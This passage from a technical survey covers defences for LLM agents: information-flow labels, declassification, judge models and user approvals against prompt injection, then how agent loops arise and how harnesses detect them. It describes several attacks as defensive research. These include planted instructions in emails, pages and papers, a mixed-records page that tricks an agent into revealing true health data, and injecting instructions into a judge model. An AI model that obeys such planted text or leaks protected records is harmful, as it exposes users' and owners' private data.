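NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 flows that needed the counterfactual test, and the baseline found 17. On Mem0, a framework for long-term memory, NeuroTaint found 7 of 10 flows and the baseline found 4.

The baseline did worse than a rule that flags everything, which suggests it is a poor stand-in for FIDES. A harness that labels the whole conversation can't miss text that an agent copies within a session, yet the baseline missed 6 of the 15 flows in which NeuroTaint's marker survived word for word. It also flagged nothing in four of the frameworks. Without those four, its F1 would still be only about 0.58, mostly because of false alarms.

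Those false alarms reflect a difference in purpose. FIDES checks before a call whether untrusted or confidential data could have affected it, and blocks the call if it can't rule that out. NeuroTaint analyzes a finished run to estimate whether the data did affect the call. By then the email has gone out, so NeuroTaint can help an investigator or reveal a missing label, but it can't prevent the leak.

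NeuroTaint also may not do as well elsewhere. On two older benchmarks, which test for unsafe actions rather than flows, it matched the baseline or beat it by 0.001. On TaintBench, Cai and colleagues normally counted two texts as similar if they scored above 0.60, but raised the threshold to 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If these policies belong to the scenarios without a flow, the higher threshold gave NeuroTaint part of the answer and reduced its false alarms.

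When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's F1 fell to 0.678, mainly because it found only 54.7% of the expected flows. Cai and colleagues attribute this partly to the stronger model, which sometimes refused to carry out the attack. TaintBench counts a flow as present if the scenario was designed to produce it, so the score does not distinguish flows that NeuroTaint missed from flows that never happened.

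The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, was more useful as a reviewer. When it checked the 203 scenarios NeuroTaint had flagged in the original test, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows.

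## Who assigns the labels, and who may lift them

If the logs show that Priya's sales figures ended up in a report to Marco, that is a leak only if Marco wasn't entitled to read them. Someone has to tell the harness who may read the data, by labelling it, and someone has to decide when the harness may relax the label. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that label assignment was under-specified in every system they surveyed, and they expect deployments to fail at that step.

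### Where labels come from

Most labels come from records that other software already keeps:

- **File permissions:** The people who may open a document become its permitted readers. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, take ownership from document permissions, email sender fields and address books.
- **Email recipients:** They and the sender become the permitted readers, as in the mailbox example.
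- **Sender authentication:** Mail servers can use DMARC, a standard for checking that an email really comes from the domain in its sender address. Costa and colleagues point out that a harness could rely on addresses that pass.
- **Tool annotations:** The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a supplier mark a tool as read-only, destructive or open to the outside world. Microsoft suggests labelling the results of open-world tools untrusted, and the results of tools that require a login private.
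- **Defaults:** In GitHub's agentic workflows, which run agents on software projects, a setting hides everything below a chosen integrity level from the agent, as GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains.

People created most of these records for other purposes, so the labels can be wrong. Suppose Priya forwards a customer's complaint to Alex, and the complaint contains an injection. Authentication confirms that the email came from the company's domain, but not who wrote the text inside it. A harness that labels the whole email as trusted also labels the injection as trusted. It could label quoted text separately, but Priya may have pasted the complaint in without quotation marks. Zhong and colleagues suggest a safer approach, which treats the subject and body as untrusted but allows the sender's address to be trusted. More calls then fail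 the check, because ordinary emails from colleagues also make the context untrusted.

The user's own request has the same weakness. Nearly every design labels it trusted, but Narisetty and colleagues note that an attacker can trick a user into pasting hostile text into the chat.

Combined data can be more sensitive than its sources. A court's list of bankruptcies is public, but matching it against a company's customer list shows which customers may be unable to pay. The company may want only its finance department to know this. The join of the two labels, however, lets everyone who can read the customer list, perhaps the whole sales team, read the result. A join is never more restrictive than its inputs require, so someone has to write a special rule for this combination. Even looking up a single customer can leak the customer's name, because the agent may put it in the web address it requests.

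Tools can also lose labels. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, one tool is allowed to send private messages, and another returns sent messages labelled public. An agent can then relabel private data as public, without breaking any rule, by messaging its own user and reading the message back.

The policies need as much care as the labels. CaMeL's rules for individual tools can express more than a comparison of labels can, but *SPA* points out that the guarantee then depends on every rule being correct and complete.

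### Relaxing a label

Even correct labels sometimes have to be lifted. Declassification permits a particular release of confidential information, for example when Priya lets Marco see the sales figures after the company has announced them. Endorsement lets the harness treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, for example when Alex has read a supplier's instructions and wants the agent to follow them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes both as controlled exceptions that agents need to complete some legitimate tasks.

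Designs differ in who makes the exception:

| Who decides | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Release confidential data only from a trusted context | The model may misunderstand what the user wanted |
| A small data type | Accept a yes-or-no answer taken from an email | An attacker can choose the answer |
| A second model | Compare an outgoing message with the protected records | The model can misjudge the message |
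| A person | Approve a call, or vouch for an email | The person may approve without reading |

The fixed rule in the first row is called robust declassification, because an injection cannot trigger the release. Garby and colleagues restrict endorsement similarly. If untrusted data determined whether the endorsement runs, the endorsed value stays untrusted. Without this restriction, an injection could make an agent endorse the attacker's own text. In their language, endorsing a value also does not change its confidentiality, so an endorsed password is still secret.

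An exception can also be too broad, for instance if permission to send one message covers the next one too. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, limits each exception to a single use and ties it to one sender, one sink, the exact content and the versions of the data that content came from. The system cannot control what the recipient does with the message.

### A second model as the judge

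Shim and colleagues studied attacks in which an outsider persuades an agent, without prompt injection, to disclose someone's private data. In one attack, the outsider shares a page that mixes true and invented health records and asks the agent to delete the entries that don't match its files. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the entries it leaves are the true ones. This attack revealed 75.6% of the sensitive items when the agent's prompt included a detailed consent procedure.

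Their defence, FlowSeal, checks outgoing calls as follows:

1. Code outside the model records which protected records the agent has read.
2. When the agent tries to write or send something, the code allows recipients whom the data's owner trusts and refuses those the owner has blocked.
3. For any other recipient, the code sends the protected records and the proposed output to a separate model, which replies "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".
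4. If the answer is "BLOCKED", the agent can ask the owner for permission.

Code determines when a check runs, so an outsider cannot persuade the agent to skip it, but a model still determines whether the content may be sent. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless this model wrongly outputs "SAFE".

Across eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items, including 2.3% in the deletion attack. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence. These results depend mostly on the judge. In another attack, which invites the agent to fill in a shared page, FlowSeal leaked 0.5%. When the researchers replaced the judge with automatic approval, the leak rate rose to 24.9%. With automatic refusal it was 1.3%, but the agent completed no harmless tasks, because every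 recipient was unknown and the simulated owners ignored requests for permission.

The judge sometimes misses sensitive facts that the agent has reworded, and it sometimes blocks messages that mention a record without revealing its contents. FlowSeal also withholds data that the owner would release. In a test where owners agreed whenever the agent asked, the agent often didn't ask, and only 32.7% of the requested items reached the recipient, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under prompt-based defences.

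FlowSeal added $0.017 to the $0.092 cost of a run and increased latency by 37%, mainly because the agent rewrote blocked messages and tried again. The added cost is low, but the tests leave out prompt injection. FlowSeal's judge reads the proposed output, so an attacker who can influence that output might be able to give the judge instructions. *Agent libOS* avoids relying on such a judge by letting a model block a release or pass it to someone else, but never approve it.

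In the labelled loop that Costa and colleagues describe in the FIDES paper, ordinary code tests each call before the tool runs, and the language model has no part in the test. Shim and colleagues write instead that the model performs all policy enforcement in FIDES, which would leave FIDES open to their attacks, but they did not run it in their experiments.

Whether FIDES would stop these attacks depends on how the outsider's messages are labeled. If the harness labels them untrusted, the confidentiality policy blocks the agent from sending the records to the outsider. If the application passes them to the agent as the user's own messages, they count as trusted, and a policy that allows releases from trusted contexts would allow the agent to send the records.

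### Asking the user

OpenAI's custom GPTs asked the user to confirm every tool call, according to Zhong and colleagues. Their own system, RTBAS, asks only when the label check cannot show that a call is safe. They compared the two approaches on 37 tasks in payments, flight booking and shopping:

| | Unnecessary requests | Missed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 29.7% | 0% |
| Never ask, and hide all private data | 0% | 51.4% |
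| RTBAS, with a model as screener | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| RTBAS, with the attention screener | 16.2% | 10.8% |

The paper's written definitions of the two error rates are swapped, but its discussion of the results makes the meaning clear. A missed request here meant that the harness hid private data the task needed, such as a card number for a flight, when it should have asked to use it, so the error did not leak the data. The sample is small, and the two screeners differ by only three tasks.

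The usual objection to asking users for permission is approval fatigue. *Flowsh* cites a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from Claude Code, its coding agent. This rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests may be harmless, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention as requests accumulated. An approval system therefore has to limit its requests to the calls that need a user's decision.

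Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reduce the number of questions put to the user by letting the agent ask for endorsement instead of approval. Suppose an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential call. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls, whereas endorsing the email first takes only one answer. Their agent, Prudentia, also takes the policies into account when planning. On AgentDojo with o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and needed 19.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed 36.8.

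These figures are counts of the questions people must answer, assuming they answer correctly. Endorsing an email is a bigger decision than approving one call, because any instruction hidden in the email becomes trusted along with the to-do list. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a matching option for declassification. Instead, the user approves each call that would share private information, because whether it may be shared depends heavily on the situation.

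Users can also decide better if they know what a call will do. The effects of shell commands are hard to predict because a short command can start a program that changes many files. *Flowsh* runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system. If the changes violate the policy, the user can approve or reject them together before they take effect. Flowsh can't undo a network request, so it blocks a suspicious one and asks the user before the agent tries again.

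*Flowsh* needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox on office work, and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The sandbox required approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe. *Flowsh*'s completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than the sandbox's on office work and 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench.

Someone other than the agent's user can endorse data. In GitHub's agentic workflows, a project's maintainers can endorse an outsider's contribution with a thumbs-up or a heart, according to GitHub's *Example*. They can also attach a refusal label, which overrides approval labels and lists of trusted users.

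### What developers can use

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework hides untrusted tool results in variables unless the developer turns this off. Developers can also choose whether a policy violation blocks the call or triggers a request for approval.

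If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its results as trusted and public. This default is risky because an unlabelled email tool would let an injection pass both checks. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. It also acknowledges that the approval requests are coarse and don't show the user the full reasoning behind a refusal.

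A gateway is a program that handles every MCP call between an agent and its tool servers, so it can add labels without any change to the agent. The master's thesis *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents a gateway named SAMOS. A developer or administrator marks each tool's sources and destinations as high or low confidentiality, and SAMOS keeps one label for the whole session. In the GitHub attack described earlier, the public request gives the session a low label, so SAMOS blocks the agent from reading the private project.

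This works only if the gateway can identify which project is private. The same GitHub tool reads both public and private projects, so one label for the tool is not enough. Ntousakis proposes either changing the tool so that it reports the confidentiality of each result, or splitting it in two. The thesis demonstrates SAMOS on this one attack and does not measure how often SAMOS blocks harmless work. Microsoft's experimental gateway supports more detailed labels, but for each tool someone has to describe the format of its results, write a function that passes labels on, and choose or write a policy.

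A gateway sees calls and results but, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, it can't observe how a model turned untrusted text into an argument that looks trustworthy. It has to treat everything it has delivered in a session as something that may influence the next call, which brings back label creep. An agent that keeps untrusted text in variables could avoid this, but only if it sends the gateway its own labels with each call. A gateway also misses text that the user pastes into the chat, tools that the agent runs without MCP, and images or links in the final answer.

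### When untrusted text has to choose the action

Labels are least helpful when the user wants the agent to act on what a stranger wrote. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to look up a recipe and buy any special ingredients. The web page has to determine the purchases, which the integrity policy forbids. They consider many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks inherently unsafe for this reason and would ask the user to confirm them. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which ones an agent can do securely.

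A harness can sometimes limit the stranger's choice to a short trusted list. If Alex asks the agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email, a policy can require the account number to match one in the company's own supplier records. The email can then determine which known supplier receives money, but cannot add a new one. If the supplier is new, Alex has to confirm the account independently, for example by calling the supplier on a phone number that did not come from the email, because looking at the account number won't show whether it is genuine.

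No such list exists when the user needs the instructions themselves, as with an installation guide. *Flowsh* describes a research paper containing a planted instruction to install a program for comparing projects. The program overwrites protected files and sends the user's confidential design document to the attacker. The approval request warns about both effects, but a genuine tool might also need to write to those files or contact a server, so the user must still judge whether the program is safe.

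## What counts as a loop, and why agents repeat themselves

Labels don't help with the other failure in the mailbox example, where the mail server is down and the assistant keeps sending the same search. No data reaches the wrong person, but the run gets longer and more expensive. To stop such a run, a harness has to distinguish pointless repetition from repetition that the task requires. This is hard, partly because people use "loop" for several different things.

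### Four meanings of "loop"

The narrowest meaning is an exact repeat. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, compare each tool call and its result with every earlier step of the run. If aₜ is the call at step t, oₜ is its result, and κ removes differences in spacing and argument order, the step has the signature

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

Step t is a looping action if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i. The results must match byte for byte. In one run, an agent counting clusters of online servers on a grid asked three times for the next unvisited server. It got the same coordinates each time because it had not marked that server as visited, so the second and third calls were looping actions.

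An agent can also alternate between actions, for example by repeatedly switching a setting on and off. A harness that compares each call only with the one before it misses this pattern. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a study of a language model working on a mechanical puzzle with movable joints, defines a loop more broadly, as any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a trial.

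Some agents keep doing new things without making progress. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, and the agents designed a protocol for working together. Whether that counts as progress depends on what their owner wanted, which can't be determined by comparing messages.

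In the fourth sense, a loop is an unbounded feedback path in the agent's code, meaning a route that can return to a costly call with no enforced limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* does not count an exit as a limit if the model's output controls that exit. By this definition, the basic agent loop contains an unbounded feedback path, since it ends only when the model returns an answer.

### Ordinary work that looks like a loop

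*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two simple tests for a running agent. The first reports a loop if the agent makes the same call twice within a window of W steps, whatever the results. The second reports that the agent is stuck if its state has not changed for k steps.

The second test depends on what "state" includes. If it includes the conversation, the state changes at every step and the test never finds a loop. If it includes only data outside the agent, an agent reading a long document appears to be stuck. One compromise is to count a step as progress if it changes outside data or returns a result that is new in this run.

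The table applies these tests to six short runs, using that compromise with k = 3. "Loop" means that the test reports a loop.

| Run | Worth doing? | Same call | Same call and result | Alternation | No progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a job four times and get "pending" each time | yes | loop | loop | – | loop |
| Call `next_page()` four times and get new orders each time | yes | loop | – | – | – |
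| Send a search four times and get the same network error | at first | loop | loop | – | loop |
| Run tests, edit the code, run the tests again and get the same failure | yes | loop | loop | – | – |
| Word a search in five ways and get the same two emails | no | – | – | – | loop |
| Switch a setting on, off, on and off, with a new version number each time | no | loop | – | loop | – |

None of the tests classifies every run correctly. Ignoring the results makes paging count as a loop. Comparing the results fixes that but still misclassifies the second test run. Chen and colleagues describe a repeated call with the same result as adding no new information, yet here the agent learns from the result that its edit didn't work. The exact test might also miss this repeat simply because the two outputs include different running times, which test programs often print.

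Rewording a search once is sensible, but a fifth wording is probably a waste. An exact test can't catch this repetition because the arguments differ, and the progress test would also miss it if each wording returned a different set of irrelevant emails.

Polling is hard to classify because waiting is useful only if something outside the agent can change the answer, and the call and its result don't show that. If the agent calls a `wait` tool between status checks, the alternation test also reports a loop. Network errors raise the same problem, since the fourth error looks the same whether the server will recover in a minute or never.

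An agent can handle a repetitive task sensibly. In *Agents of Chaos*, a user asked an agent to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. The agent checked at increasing intervals for about three minutes and then stopped. People can misjudge whether agents are stuck in a loop. In the same study, an owner shut down an agent that seemed to be in an endless exchange with another one, then learned that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

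If a loop is defined as an unbounded feedback path, all six runs are classified the same way, because whether such a path exists depends only on the code around them. Any of the runs could continue indefinitely if that code sets no step limit. A limit prevents this, but the harness might still execute hundreds of useless calls before reaching it.

Chen and colleagues tested some broader definitions of a loop. They counted calls as near-duplicates if the same tool returned an identical result for different arguments, or if the arguments differed only slightly. Such calls appeared in 75.7% of tasks, and more often in tasks the agent solved than in those it failed. A detector that treated them all as loops would interrupt a lot of good work. A detector that ignored results would also raise many false alarms, since about 30% of repeated calls returned something new when the harness summarised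 the agent's history.

### Why no program can always tell

A developer might hope to check in advance whether an agent will stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. Suppose that someone had written such a checker, `halts`. A programmer could then write:

```
contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        repeat forever
    else:
        stop
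```

`contrary` runs forever if the checker returns "stops", and stops if the checker returns "doesn't stop". The checker is wrong either way, so a checker that works for all programs cannot exist. A checker that works for all agents cannot exist either, because an agent could run any given program and return an answer when that program ends, so the checker would also work for all programs.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that a single query to a language model always ends, because the surrounding code cuts off the output after a fixed number of tokens. But when a developer puts the model in a loop and lets its output decide when to stop, the token limit no longer guarantees that the whole system will stop.

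Turing's result allows for checkers that work on many programs and answer "unknown" for the rest. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 programs from a competition for such checkers. If GPT-5 had answered only when ten attempts agreed, it would have come second, but it produced a valid proof for only 41.4% of the programs it correctly identified as running forever. An agent's code is harder to analyse in one respect, because whether the agent stops can depend on a mail server or on what the model happens to write.

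Watching the run can't settle the question either, because after 500 replies of "pending", the next one may be "done". A repeat does prove that a program will never stop if each step depends only on the program's complete state and that state recurs, since everything after it must then recur too. An agent's exact repeat of a call proves much less, because the conversation is now one call longer, the model may choose its words partly at random, and the outside world may have changed.

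Limiting both the number of steps and the time each can take guarantees that a run ends, though it doesn't show whether the agent would have stopped without the limits. If the harness ends the run after N steps and cuts off any step that takes more than s seconds, the run ends within N × s seconds, whatever the model writes. With 50 steps of at most three minutes each, that is two and a half hours. Melo and colleagues propose a global step counter for the same reason. The drawback is that a step limit also ends some runs that would have succeeded with one more step.

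The counter has to cover every route back to a costly call. For example, a limit inside a nested agent does not stop an outer loop from repeatedly restarting that agent.

### How often agents repeat a call

Chen and colleagues measured exact repeats on CodeGym, a set of programming problems that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. They gave each agent 300 tasks and up to 30 turns per task. In some runs, the agent kept its full history. In others, whenever the history exceeded a set length, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and replaced the rest with a summary that the same model wrote. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one looping action.

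| Model | Full history | Summarised history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 34.3 |

Summaries made loops more common in every model except Llama, which looped just as often without them. The Gemini figures understate the effect because they include tasks too short to need a summary. On the 139 tasks where the harness summarised Gemini 3.1 Pro's history, its loop rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%.

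More frequent summaries also led to more loops. Qwen3-8B looped in 51.0% of runs when the harness summarised at 8,192 tokens, 57.3% at 4,096 and 64.7% at 2,048. These limits are far smaller than the context windows of commercial agents, and the Gemini limit was only 1,400 tokens. The results show how losing history affects an agent, but they can't be used to predict how often a commercial product will loop.

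### What happens when the record is missing

A summary could cause loops by omitting a call the agent has already made. To test this, Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 histories from 253 tasks, each ending just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the history included it and 48.8% when it didn't. Since the two versions differed only in whether they included the call and its result, the omission caused the extra repeats.

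Another experiment tested which part of the record matters. It used 150 points where the agent had looped and 80 where a retry was reasonable because the same call had already returned different results. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B repeated the call.

| What the history contained | After a loop (%) | Reasonable retry (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the steps before the call first ran | 73.7 | 68.4 |
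| A note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9 | 66.7 |
| The same note, with the result the call would return | 29.0 | 20.6 |
| The full record of the call and its result | 16.5 | 51.7 |
| Everything except that record | 53.3 | 64.8 |

At the looping points, merely having proposed the call did not affect repetition. Knowing the result reduced it, and having the full record reduced it further. At the retry points, the agent still called again about half the time when it had the full record, so even this small model can distinguish useful retries from loops to some extent.

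Missing records explain only part of the looping. In 25.2% of runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose full record was still in its context. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. Even when the summaries included an explicit list of past actions, 52.0% to 62.7% of runs still contained a loop.

Small chances also add up over a run. If an agent had an independent 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each of 11 steps, it would have a 31% chance of doing so at least once. That is close to the 29.0% of full-history runs that looped, but the estimate is rough because the 3.3% covers only repeats of the latest call.

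### Repeating as the easy option

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines repetition in the text a model writes while working through a problem. One cause is that repeating a step can be easier for the model to learn than taking the right next one.

Suppose that the training examples repeat a known fact with probability p and otherwise take the correct next step, which is one of n equally common steps depending on the problem. A model that can't tell which step fits which problem learns to give each of them the probability

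(1 − p)/n

while repetition keeps the probability p. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, each possible next step gets 0.07. The examples made progress 70% of the time, but a model that always picks its most likely option will repeat itself every time.

Models can also make the same mistake whenever they reach a similar point. In one case, a model made an error in a counting problem, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error several times. Repetition also reinforces itself, because the more often a model has repeated a passage, the more confident it becomes about continuing it.

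A similar process could affect tool calls. Repeating a search is easy, while the right next call may depend on details the model has not understood. *Probing an Embodied LLM* adds that a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the model is shown the same situation again and little prompts it to try something else.

The comparison has a limit, though. Pipis and colleagues found that choosing words more randomly greatly reduced repeated text, but when Chen and colleagues made Qwen3-8B's choices more random, it looped in 63.3% of runs with summaries, up from 57.3%.

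### Do loops cause failure?

Runs with loops fail more often. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed in Chen and colleagues' tests with summaries.

| Model | With a loop | Without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6 | 11.7 |

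Loops could cause some of these failures by using up the 30 turns. But a hard task could also cause both the loop and the failure. Pipis and colleagues found that a small reasoning model repeated itself in 51% of its attempts at hard math problems and 13% of those at easy ones. Hard tasks also tend to take more steps, which gives the agent more chances to repeat a call.

Repeats that return new information help separate the two explanations. With the full history, the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) were 1.62 times as high for tasks with an exact repeat as for tasks without one. For tasks where a repeated call returned something new, they were 2.00 times as high. Those calls gave the agent new information, so their link with failure probably reflects task difficulty.

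Chen and colleagues also trained models to avoid looping actions, which allows a rough test. If loops caused the whole gap in Qwen3-8B's failure rates, reducing the share of looping runs from 57.3% to 6.1% should have raised its success rate by about

(0.573 − 0.061) × 17.2 = 8.8 percentage points

The success rate rose by 0.8 points. For Qwen3-14B, the share fell from 42.9% to 12.3%. The same calculation predicts a gain of 7.1 points from that drop, and the success rate rose by 7.2. Qwen3-32B gained 7.1 points, but there are no separate failure rates for its looping runs, so this gain can't be compared with a predicted one.

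The simplest explanation is that the smallest model usually couldn't solve the tasks it looped on, while the larger models often could once they stopped repeating themselves. But the training also had other effects. Qwen3-8B's average run fell from 15.00 steps to 4.67, so it may have given up too early on some tasks, which would hide a benefit from avoiding loops. The larger models may have learned something useful besides avoiding repeats.

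A loop is also a poor reason to abandon a run immediately. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 52% of its tasks in runs that contained a loop, and ending each run at the first exact repeat would have prevented nearly all of those successes.

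## Detecting and stopping loops

Most detectors interrupt a run only after several repeats, because many runs recover after repeating a call. The usual design, a sliding-window detector, counts how often the same call appears among the agent's latest steps. It extends the same-call test in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* by letting the designer set a higher threshold and compare results as well as calls.

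### The sliding-window detector

After each tool call, the harness does the following:

1. It puts the call in a standard form, for example by sorting the arguments and removing extra spaces.
2. It computes a hash of the tool's name and arguments and, in some designs, the result. A hash function turns any text into a short code. Identical texts always give the same code and different texts almost never do, so the harness can compare long results cheaply.
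3. It adds the hash to a list of the last W steps and drops the oldest entry.
4. It counts how many entries in the list match the new hash.
5. If the count reaches a threshold k, it warns the model, refuses the call or stops the run.

If the hash leaves out the result, the harness can run the whole check before it executes the call. If the hash includes the result, the harness has to execute the call first, so it detects a repeat only after running it. The coding agent atomcode avoids this by comparing the results of earlier calls. Once two identical calls have returned the same output, it blocks the third before it runs.

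Suppose Alex asks the assistant to export some sales data, collect the emails about Project X and move a meeting. The run contains two exact repeats of a search, an alternation between two meeting times and a legitimate poll of the export job:

| Step | Call | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_emails("Project X")` | 2 emails | first search |
| 2 | `search_emails("Project X")` | 2 emails | exact repeat |
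| 3 | `job_status(7)` | pending | poll |
| 4 | `set_meeting("15:00")` | saved | alternation |
| 5 | `set_meeting("16:00")` | saved | alternation |
| 6 | `set_meeting("15:00")` | saved | alternation |
| 7 | `set_meeting("16:00")` | saved | alternation |
| 8 | `job_status(7)` | pending | poll |
| 9 | `search_emails("Project X")` | 2 emails | exact repeat |
| 10 | `job_status(7)` | done | poll |

The next table shows the steps at which the detector reports a loop, depending on the window W, the threshold k and whether the hash includes the result.

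| W | k | Without results | With results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 9, 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 2, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 3 | none | none |
| 5 | 2 | 2, 6, 7, 10 | 2, 6, 7 |

With a window of ten and a threshold of three, the detector that ignores results reports the poll at step 10. If the harness blocks that call, the assistant never receives the result showing that the export has finished. A detector that also compares results avoids this false alarm but still misses the alternation. Lowering the threshold to two catches the alternation but, in the longer window, also reports the second "pending" as a loop.

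The best row for this run is the last one, with results, but only because the two "pending" replies are five steps apart. If the assistant had polled twice in a row, the detector would have reported the poll. A separate rule for alternation is more reliable. If xₜ is the hash at step t, the rule reports a loop when

xₜ = xₜ₋₂ and xₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₃, with xₜ ≠ xₜ₋₁

In this run, that happens only at step 7.

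Small differences in the text can hide a loop. If each search result included the time of the search, the results at steps 1, 2 and 9 would all differ, and a detector that compares results would miss both repeats at every setting. The harness can remove the times before it computes the hash, but in some results the time is the only useful thing that changes.

Rewording also defeats the comparison. If the assistant searched for "Project X update" at step 9 and got the same two emails, no version of the detector would match that search to the earlier ones. The standard form helps only with differences that the programmer anticipated. For example, the coding agent vtcode treats several ways of writing the same folder as equal and merges alternative names for the same parameter.

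### Detectors in coding agents

OpenHands, an open platform for software agents, turns its detector on by default. According to OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, it reports that an agent is stuck in five situations:

- The same action returns the same result four times.
- The same action leads to an error three times.
- The agent sends three messages in a row without any progress or input from the user.
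- Two pairs of action and result alternate.
- The agent repeatedly exceeds its context window.

The detector would not trigger in Alex's run, because no call occurs more than twice in a row and the alternation lasts only four steps. The documentation gives the threshold for alternation as six cycles, but a 2025 version of the OpenHands code checks the last six steps, which is three cycles.

The detector's definition of "identical" matters as much as its threshold. For terminal commands, the 2025 code compares only the command and its exit code, which shows whether the command succeeded. If an agent runs the same command four times to check a long job and it prints 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the code counts four identical results and reports a loop just as the job finishes. The current documentation describes comparing the content of results, which would avoid this false alarm. However, OpenHands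 also compares the thought the model writes with each action, so an agent that repeats a command but words its reasoning differently each time may escape detection.

The coding agent Crush allows more repetition. Its source file *loop_detection.go* hashes each step's tool calls and results together, and reports a loop when the same hash appears more than five times in the last ten steps. This rule can't detect a steady alternation between two steps, because each appears exactly five times in the window.

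*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a stricter detector in the agent OPENDEV. Its developers had seen agents repeatedly read a non-existent file. Their existing safeguards, a limit on iterations and a counter of consecutive reads, reacted late and didn't distinguish reading one file repeatedly from reading many files. The new detector hashes each call's tool and arguments, keeps the last 20 hashes and catches a loop within three repetitions. It doesn't check results, so it can mistake polling for a loop.

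Developers have tried several ways to separate polls and other useful repeats from loops:

- **Time:** A plugin that connects Google's Gemini models to the note-taking program Obsidian blocks a call after three identical ones within 30 seconds, according to its *Loop Detection* page. A poll every 20 seconds passes, but so does a loop that takes 20 seconds per round.
- **Changes to the outside world:** When an agent makes a new change, such as editing a file, atomcode clears its window, so running the same tests after each new edit doesn't count as repetition. Taken literally, this rule would miss an agent that alternates between two edits, because each edit would clear the record of the other.
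- **Rules for each tool:** OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, lets developers choose which arguments to compare. A developer can ignore a timestamp that changes with every call, or exempt a particular call altogether.

OpenRouter's detector counts streaks of repeated calls instead of using a window. A streak grows when the model repeats a call after receiving its result, even if the agent used other tools in between. Five identical calls in a single turn count as one, because the model had not yet received any results. Changing the arguments resets the streak, so the detector would miss the alternation between 15:00 and 16:00 no matter how long it lasted.

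Polls remain a problem because legitimate polling can turn into a loop without any change in the calls. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported this in a forum post titled *Bug*. A command had finished and the user could see its output, but the status tool kept returning "RUNNING", so the agent kept polling until the user cancelled the run. A maximum waiting time for each job would interrupt this agent, but a detector that exempts polls never would.

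OpenClaw's *Loop detection* describes an agent that leaves its general detector off by default but turns on a narrower one after it shortens the conversation history. If the agent then repeats a call and gets the same result, the harness ends the run. Checking at this point makes sense because Chen and colleagues found that agents loop more often after the harness summarises their history.

Some products may have no loop detector. Comments in *loop_guard.rs*, a source file in the coding agent Koda, state that Claude Code and Codex have none and rely on the model instead. Koda is a competitor, and either product may have changed since the comments were written.

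### Checking for similarity and progress

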